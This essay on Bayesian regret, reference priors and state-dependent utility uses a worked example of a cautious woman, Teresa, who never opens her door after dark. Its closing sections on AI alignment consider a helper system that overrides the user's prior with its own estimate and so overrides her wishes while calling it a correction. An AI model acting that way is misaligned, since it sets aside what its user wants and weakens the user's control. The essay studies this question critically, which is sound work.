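Any policy is optimal under some prior, so a researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the behaviour can make poor behaviour look optimal. Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised a broader version of this problem in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They argued that many Bayesian models of the mind succeed because of convenient assumptions about the environment, which researchers seldom check by measuring it. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that researchers can adjust a model's assumptions until it fits and too rarely compare it with non-Bayesian alternatives.

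Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that experiments can test particular Bayesian models, but no single experiment can refute the Bayesian framework itself. They also argued that critics should judge the framework against specific alternatives.

The reply is convincing only where a particular model could have failed. The Beta priors of Steyvers and colleagues meet this condition. In their ten-try example, pond 4 is not the right choice under any Beta prior. A simple rule also described about half their players better than optimal play under any such prior did. Their comparison penalises flexibility too, because it averages a model's success over all its possible settings instead of using only the best ones. The simulated learner of Reverdy and colleagues was less likely to fail, because they adjusted its settings to reproduce patterns they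 had already seen.

| Study | Source of the assumed prior | Test on new games or data |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Fitted to each person | None |
| Zhang and Yu | Fitted to everyone together, and to each person | Withheld games of the same kind |
| Acuña and Schrater | Chosen by the researchers, not fitted | None |
| Reverdy and colleagues | Adjusted to reproduce typical regret curves | None |
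| Dubey and colleagues | No numerical prior | New players on altered games |

Testing a model's predictions on withheld games guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't establish that the players held the belief the model assumes. Forgetting or a liking for variety would affect a person's choices in the withheld games too. It would be more convincing to estimate someone's prior in one task and use it to predict their choices in a different one, which none of these researchers did.

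Researchers can also vary what people know. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* describes a game with six options and changing payoffs, which participants played about 500 times. The researchers told one group nothing about how the outcomes arose, and told a second group everything except that the payoffs could suddenly jump. A third group got full instructions, to replicate an earlier experiment. If the groups play differently, the instructions must have caused the difference, so researchers don't have to infer a prior from the choices alone.

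Fitting a convenient prior distorts a regret score less than the objection suggests. It can lead the evaluator to attribute regret to false beliefs instead of poor planning, but the total regret changes only if the evaluator also uses the fitted prior as the reference prior, which the fitting procedure does not justify.

### From games to lives

Reverdy and colleagues treat regret as a tool for analysing performance rather than something with direct psychological relevance. The researchers in the bandit experiments could calculate regret because they had set the payoffs. To calculate regret for another person's career or marriage, an evaluator would have to estimate the payoffs of the options that person did not choose.

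The tasks were also short. The three kinds of regret curve were indistinguishable for the grid players' first 30 choices, and the straight and power curves separated only near the ninetieth. Fifteen tries at a pond can show whether someone starts out sensibly, but not whether their average loss would approach zero over the years, as a no-regret learner's does.

Mistakes in these experiments were also minor and reversible. Participants fishing for frogs could return to any pond on the next try, and dying in the video game only sent the player back to the start. We therefore can't learn from these experiments how well people recognise traps, and someone who explores the ponds boldly may be reckless with their savings.

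The utilities are less certain than the payoffs. Acuña and Schrater paid people in proportion to their winnings, and Reverdy and colleagues told players that pay depended on points, so there is some reason to think these players wanted to score well. But Zhang and Yu found that people often left a pond just after catching a frog, more often than even the study's best model predicted. If some of those players were bored and wanted a change, they caught fewer frogs but did not necessarily lose anything they cared about.

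## Whether choosing the prior is a value judgement

Two evaluators can agree about everything a person did and still disagree about how competent the person is, because they average regret using different reference priors. One objection is that choosing a prior is a value judgement, in which the evaluator decides which failures matter. The formula for Bayesian regret gives this objection some support, because it multiplies the probability of each environment by the utility lost there. An evaluator who changes one can cancel the effect by changing the other.

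### Exchanging probability for concern

Suppose that utility can depend on the environment as well as on the history, so that a person may care more about a payment in one environment than about the same payment in another. Start from the prior $w$ and take any other prior $q$ that gives some weight to each of the same environments. Now multiply all the utilities in each environment by $w(\mu)/q(\mu)$. Regret there grows or shrinks by the same factor, and

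$$\sum_{\mu} q(\mu)\left[\frac{w(\mu)}{q(\mu)}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)\right] = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu).$$

Every policy keeps the Bayesian regret it had before. Expected utility doesn't change either, so the same policies remain optimal.

In the A/B example, lowering the probability of "good" from 50 to 10 per cent divides it by five, so the utilities in that environment have to be five times as large. The probability of "bad" rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so the utilities there have to shrink to five-ninths of their original size. The person now cares nine times as much about a payment in the good environment as about the same payment in the bad one.

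| | Even odds, equal concern | 10% chance of "good", nine times the concern there |
|---|---|---|
| Always A: regret if good | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Always A: Bayesian regret | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 15.0 = 1.5 |
| Explorer: regret if bad | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| Explorer: Bayesian regret | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.167 = 0.15 |

These two people would make the same choices in any decision about A and B. Suppose that choosing B commits a person to it for all ten days. Someone who gives the two environments even odds and cares about them equally expects 5.0 from either A or B, so they are indifferent. Someone who gives "good" a 10 per cent chance and cares about both equally expects only 2.6 from B and refuses it. If they instead care nine times as much about the good environment, this exactly offsets its lower probability and they are indifferent again.

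Kosoy mentions the exchange in a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Some ways of redefining a person's prior and utility function together leave the decision problem unchanged, so she suggests that a theory of inferring both should aim to recover only their product. In her version utility depends on histories alone, which makes a small difference to regret. Ten days of A give the same history in both environments, so that history must have the same utility in both. Rescaling the histories that include B still allows a move from even odds to 10 per cent. The person's choices stay the same, but the known-world optimum in the good environment becomes 40, and everyone's Bayesian regret rises by 2.0. The explorer is still 1.35 ahead of the stayer. The exchange therefore preserves comparisons between people in either version, but it may change absolute scores.

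### Why choices don't reveal a prior

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because how good an outcome is may depend on the state of the world in which it happens. Money, for example, may be worth less to someone who is too ill to spend it. The problem undermines an idea from the 1930s, that the bets a person would accept on an event show how probable they think it is. Leonard Savage seemed to have made this idea rigorous in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a unique probability distribution.

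The uniqueness, however, holds only if each outcome is equally good in every state. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) shows that any distribution that gives every state some probability fits the same choices equally well if one rescales the utilities. The rescaled version satisfies all of Savage's axioms, including the ones meant to keep the value of outcomes constant across states. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls constant value a convention. The axioms don't imply it, and no choice could disprove it.

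Baccelli illustrates this with an example based on Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), retold here with invented currencies. A woman is indifferent between winning one crown if it rains tomorrow and winning one crown if it stays dry. A crown will be worth one dollar if it rains and 50 cents if it doesn't, so she is also indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and 50 cents if it stays dry. Two observers can both describe her bets correctly and still disagree about her beliefs. One assumes that a crown is equally good to her in any weather and concludes that she gives rain a probability of one half. The other assumes this about a dollar and concludes that she gives it a probability of one third.

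Frank Ramsey's older method relied on an "ethically neutral" event, one that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Baccelli objects that assuming such an event exists largely assumes the problem away.

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed separating beliefs from concern by watching people who can influence which state comes about. Suppose someone will choose A every day and can pay a small fee to make the environment good. If they care equally about payments in both environments, they gain nothing by paying the fee, since A yields 5.0 in either. Someone who cares nine times as much about payments in the good environment would pay it. But so would someone who likes the good environment for other reasons, and people can seldom control whether a job or a town will be good.

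Many researchers thought that this was the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli shows that there is another way when people don't maximise expected utility. Suppose someone thinks the chance of "good" could be anything from 30 to 60 per cent and judges every bet by its worst case. They use 30 per cent for a bet that pays in the good environment and 60 per cent for one that pays in the bad environment. No single rescaling of utilities can reproduce the effect of both. The result also assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state and the chosen act together. For people who maximise expected utility, as the Bayes-optimal policy does, the problem remains.

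Evidence other than choices can help. Baccelli argues in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* that a complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, such as hypothetical ones. An evaluator could ask the two people in the table what they would do if they learned that the chance of "good" was one half. The person with equal concern would be indifferent about committing to B, and the person who cares nine times as much about the good environment would prefer to commit. An evaluator can also ask people how likely they think something is, although economists have traditionally distrusted such answers. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead look for an economic reason to select one of the many distributions that fit the choices.

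The two people still differ in what they expect. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The person who gives the good environment a 10 per cent chance will be surprised to find themselves in it, unlike the person who gives it 50 per cent.

The convention does affect whether an evaluator can accuse someone of a false belief. The pessimist who gives "good" a 5 per cent chance and always chooses A makes the same choices as someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance but cares 19 times as much about the bad environment. Under the first description, the person loses 1.35 through false belief, measured against a half-and-half reference prior. Under the second, the person has no false belief, and choosing A every day is the best policy. An evaluator who defines utility on histories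 alone is using the first description.

### A cautious person in a safe town

Doubling an environment's weight in the evaluator's prior, relative to the others, has the same effect on a ranking as deciding that failures there matter twice as much. An evaluator could therefore present a view about which failures are serious as if it were an estimate of probability, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose Teresa grew up in a town where people who knocked on the door after dark were often robbers. She now lives in a town where they are nearly always neighbours. She still never opens the door after dark, and has never asked anyone whether it is safe. Keeping the door shut is worth 0. Opening it is worth 1 on average in a safe town and −4 in a dangerous one. Asking around would reliably tell her which kind of town she is in, at a one-time loss of 3 in effort and embarrassment.

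Let $d$ be the weight of "dangerous" in the reference prior. If Teresa expects only one more caller, asking isn't worth the trouble, and her choice is between keeping the door shut, which has a Bayesian regret of $1-d$, and opening it, which has $4d$. Keeping it shut is better when $d$ is above 20 per cent. An evaluator who puts $d$ at 10 per cent would say that she ought to open the door. Another evaluator might agree about the 10 per cent but side with Teresa in keeping it shut, because they think losses in dangerous towns matter more than two and a quarter times as much as losses in other towns.

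With 100 callers to come, someone who never opens the door loses 100 in a safe town, someone who always opens it loses 400 in a dangerous one, and someone who asks first loses 3 in either. The table lists the policy with the least Bayesian regret under each of five reference priors. The percentages are illustrative, except those in Teresa's own prior.

| Reference prior | Chance of danger | Best with one caller | Best with 100 callers |
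|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa's own | 99% | Keep shut | Keep shut |
| Shaped by evolution | 30% | Keep shut | Ask first |
| Simplicity | 67% | Keep shut | Ask first |
| The evaluator's evidence | 0.1% | Open | Open |
| Declared in advance | 10% | Open | Ask first |

#### Her own prior

Teresa is competent by her own prior, even though she has never asked anyone. At 99 per cent, keeping the door shut for 100 callers has an expected regret of only 1, while asking would lose 3. Using her own prior takes account of her point of view but, as with the landlord who was certain about his boiler, it can't show that the certainty is the problem. It would also make it hard to compare her with anyone else, because each person's regret would be averaged over different environments.

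#### A prior shaped by evolution

One could instead weight environments by how often our ancestors met them. Teresa would look more competent under this weighting, since fear of strangers at night was presumably useful for a long time. But natural selection acts on behaviour and its effects on reproduction. Overestimating danger and caring more about dangerous situations would both have kept people indoors, so selection would have favoured them equally. Our evolved tendencies may well be closer to a product of probabilities and stakes than to a prior. Those stakes were also reproductive, so they may differ from Teresa's own, especially if she doesn't want children.

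#### A simplicity prior

A simplicity prior favours one side in Teresa's case, though it might seem neutral. After her childhood, "callers are dangerous everywhere" is a shorter hypothesis than "callers are dangerous there but not here". If it is shorter by one bit, it gets twice the weight, which gives the 67 per cent. With a different universal machine, the second hypothesis could be shorter, and if it were shorter by more than two bits, an evaluator would tell her to open the door to a single caller.

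#### The evaluator's evidence

An evaluator knows from the crime figures that the town is safe. If they put that knowledge into the reference prior, the best policy is to open the door to everyone without asking. This is in effect the known-world standard, and it would give full marks to a newcomer who opened the door without knowing whether the town was safe.

The evaluator can avoid this by using only the evidence that Teresa had or could easily have obtained. Her years in a quiet street should have lowered her estimate, but how much depends on what she should have believed when she arrived, which is again a question about a prior.

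#### Assumptions declared in advance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet recommends that a test of intelligence state which priors it assumes. He means built-in knowledge, not a probability distribution over environments. His own test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, assumes that the solver knows about things like objects, counting and simple geometry. He chose these priors because psychologists believe humans have them from birth or very early childhood, so people and machines can start with roughly the same knowledge.

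Under this approach, Teresa's evaluator would announce before the assessment that it covers, say, ten kinds of town, one of them dangerous, and that it assumes no local knowledge. Anyone can then see what the score covers and object to it. The evaluator also can't pick a prior afterwards to excuse or condemn her. But declaring an assumption doesn't make it correct. Someone from a war zone could still reasonably complain that the list has too few dangerous towns.

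### What time settles

The last column of the table shows the strongest reason not to worry about the choice of prior. With 100 callers to come, asking first has the lowest regret for every chance of danger between 0.75 and 97 per cent. With 1,000 callers, the range widens to between 0.075 and 99.7 per cent. Because asking adds so little regret in either town, evaluators who would have disagreed if there were only one caller can agree that Teresa should have asked someone by now, unless one of them is nearly certain about the answer.

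This depends on her being able to find out whether the town is dangerous without losing much. Suppose instead that she can learn only by opening the door, and that in a dangerous town the first caller would kill her. One person calls each day, answering the door in a safe town gains her 1, and a day of life is worth 99. Over $T$ days, keeping the door shut loses $T$ in a safe town and opening it loses $99T$ in a dangerous one. She should therefore keep it shut if $d$ is above 1 per cent, whatever $T$ is. If she does, an evaluator who puts $d$ at 2 per cent will call her sensible and one who puts it at half a per cent will call her timid, and they will still disagree however many days she has.

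Kosoy concedes the point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she compares the prior of an AI system with that of the person it works for. She writes that a difference between them doesn't matter as long as everything is learnable. Because the real world has traps, she says, the difference does matter, "but perhaps not critically". That qualification is an unproven hope. It seems reasonable for someone choosing a dentist, but in Teresa's second case the answer depends on the disagreement between 2 per cent and half a per cent, which is small by most standards.

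### What simplicity settles

Complexity penalties rule out priors that contain a contrived hell for anyone who disobeys a particular policy, but they do little to settle ordinary disagreements. The two evaluators who put the danger at 2 per cent and at half a per cent differ by about two bits, and changing the universal machine can easily shift the weights by more than that.

Simplicity also gives some support to Savage's convention, because "a payment is equally good everywhere" is shorter than a list of multipliers. But the difference is small, since specifying that someone cares nine times as much about one environment takes only a few bits. A little evidence of this from the person's diary or conversation should be enough for an evaluator to accept the longer description.

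### What accuracy settles

A more basic reply is that probabilities, unlike values, can be checked against the facts. If 10 per cent of the towns Teresa might have moved to are dangerous, then 10 per cent is a better estimate than 99 per cent. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 99 per cent about each of these towns has an average squared difference of 0.88, compared with 0.09 for someone who says 10 per cent, regardless of how much either of them cares about robbery.

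Probability and concern can be exchanged without changing what a person chooses, so choices alone can't separate the two. Probabilities are still distinct from preferences, because they make claims about the world that others can check. If someone thinks that 10 per cent of towns are dangerous, others can compare that figure with crime statistics, but caring nine times as much about one environment as another isn't a claim they could check this way.

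This reply works well for a person's own prior but less well for the reference prior. The evaluator already knows which town Teresa lives in, and the most accurate probability of danger there is practically zero. If accuracy were the only aim, the evaluator would have to use that figure and would again be judging her by the actual world. A reference prior has to leave out some of what the evaluator knows. It covers the towns where she might have lived, and accuracy can't determine which towns those are. They could be the other towns in her county, all the towns that people from her birthplace move to, or every place that has ever had doors, and each group has its own true rate of danger.

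The purpose of the assessment usually narrows the choice. An aid agency that wants to know whether Teresa can look after herself abroad should use the towns it sends people to. If half of them are dangerous, which it can look up, it should weight danger at 50 per cent. A therapist who wants to know whether her caution is ruining her evenings should use the places where she is likely to spend them. Both could get their percentages right and still reach opposite verdicts about the same caller without either making a mistake, because they want to know about different abilities.

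### Three charges that are easy to confuse

People who call the prior a value judgement often switch between three claims. The first is that the prior affects the verdict. This is true, but an evaluator can measure the effect by repeating the calculation with other priors, as in the table. The effect will be small for most repeated and reversible decisions.

Another argument that choosing the prior is a value judgement is that evidence can't settle which prior is right. This is correct if the only evidence is a record of choices and the prior in question is the person's own. If we also know what the person says, or what they would choose in hypothetical cases, we can often tell what their prior is. For the reference prior, evidence can determine the weights once someone has said what the assessment is for. Evidence helps least with environments so rare that nobody has a record of them, and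 these include many of the traps.

The remaining claim, that the prior expresses values, doesn't follow from the other two. For example, nobody will ever know whether it rained on a certain hill on a particular morning 10,000 years ago, but an estimate of the probability doesn't express anyone's values. To show that a weight in the prior expresses values, one has to show that somebody chose it because of what they wanted to happen or what they thought mattered.

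Kosoy gives an example in which the prior clearly expresses a value judgement. She considers several agents that are exact copies of one another and run the same policy, but have different roles in a game, with different payoffs. The agents cannot learn from any observation how likely each role was, so that probability has to come from their prior. The best policy maximises the sum of the payoffs in all the roles, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose two people who think exactly alike settle on a rule for dividing income before learning who will be the employer and who the employee. The rule gives both roles equal weight if their prior makes the roles equally likely, but favours the employer if it assigns that role a probability of 70%. Kosoy remarks that the prior can then be regarded as defining a "notion of fairness".

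Teresa's case is more mixed. How many towns are dangerous is a matter of fact, but which towns belong in the assessment depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who gives danger more weight in the prior because robbery is terrible is letting a value judgement set a probability. It would be more honest to account for how bad robbery is in the utilities, which are supposed to be Teresa's and which she can dispute.

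### Acting on someone else's beliefs

A helper has to choose a prior too. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes that an AI system is aligned with its user if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. She argues that a user choosing which system to run, with only their own beliefs to go by, would rationally pick one like this.

She anticipates the question of why anyone wouldn't prefer a system with more accurate beliefs, and answers that the system can start from the user's beliefs and then learn things the user hasn't. Suppose an AI system answers Teresa's door and has read the police records, which are a thousand times more likely if the town is safe than if it is dangerous. The system starts from Teresa's odds of 99 to 1 for danger, and the records change them to 99 to 1,000, a probability of about 9 per cent. That is below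 the threshold of 20 per cent, so the system opens the door to the next caller. It has used Teresa's prior and still done better than she would have.

An obvious objection is that the criterion preserves errors that are held firmly enough. If Teresa were 99.999 per cent sure of danger, the same records would lower that only to about 99 per cent, and the door would stay shut. If she believed that the police invented their figures, the records would make no difference, because her beliefs include beliefs about what counts as evidence. A system might overcome the first problem over a lifetime of quiet evenings, but it may not have that long if the choice is irreversible. More police records would not help it overcome the second.

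Still, the alternative is riskier than it looks, because probability can be exchanged for concern. Teresa's behaviour at the door fits a 99 per cent belief in danger with equal concern, but it also fits a reasonable 10 per cent belief with 891 times as much concern about what happens in a dangerous town, perhaps because a robbery there would bring back what she went through as a child. The multiplier is extreme, but milder versions are easy to imagine. A system that uses only the product of her prior and her utility function doesn't have to determine which description is right. New evidence multiplies the weights by the same factors in both cases, so after reading the police records the system would open the door in either case.

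If the system replaced her prior with its own estimate of 10 per cent and assumed equal concern, it would open the door even without the records. That would correct an error if Teresa overestimates the danger, but if she has good reason to dread it, the system would be overriding what she wants while treating this as a correction. A helper therefore has to separate a person's beliefs from her values before it can improve on the beliefs, and it can't do that from her choices alone. It also needs to separate them if it can change how dangerous the town is, for instance by getting the street lit, because it then has to know how much she cares about living in a safer town.

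Kosoy also favours starting from the user's beliefs because a system with very different starting beliefs may become convinced of a hypothesis that the user would never have accepted, and act on it disastrously. Shared evidence may not bring the two together, because an ordinary agent's prior is about its own actions and observations, so two priors that look alike can mean different things. In her example, Alice is much more influential than Bob, so she has more reason than he does to suspect that she is living in a simulation. Kosoy conjectures that agents that don't give themselves such a special place would reach similar conclusions from similar priors and mostly shared evidence. She hasn't proved this, and isn't sure that people are agents of this kind.

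The criterion takes the user's values as given, along with their beliefs. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that standard decision theories allow uncertainty about facts but keep values fixed. It extends one such theory to people who refine their values, and proves a counterpart of the theorem that information is worth having. Teresa might discover, after a few evenings with the neighbours, that she likes company more than she had thought. A system that maximised her original utility function would have no reason to help her find this out.

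Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than serve a user's preferences as such. They think everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. A good assistant in Teresa's house would presumably tell her what the police records show, more than once if necessary, and leave the door shut if she still wanted it shut, which is roughly what most of us would expect of a human assistant. The negotiators would have to decide how hard the assistant may press her, and whether it may do more when she couldn't undo the mistake.
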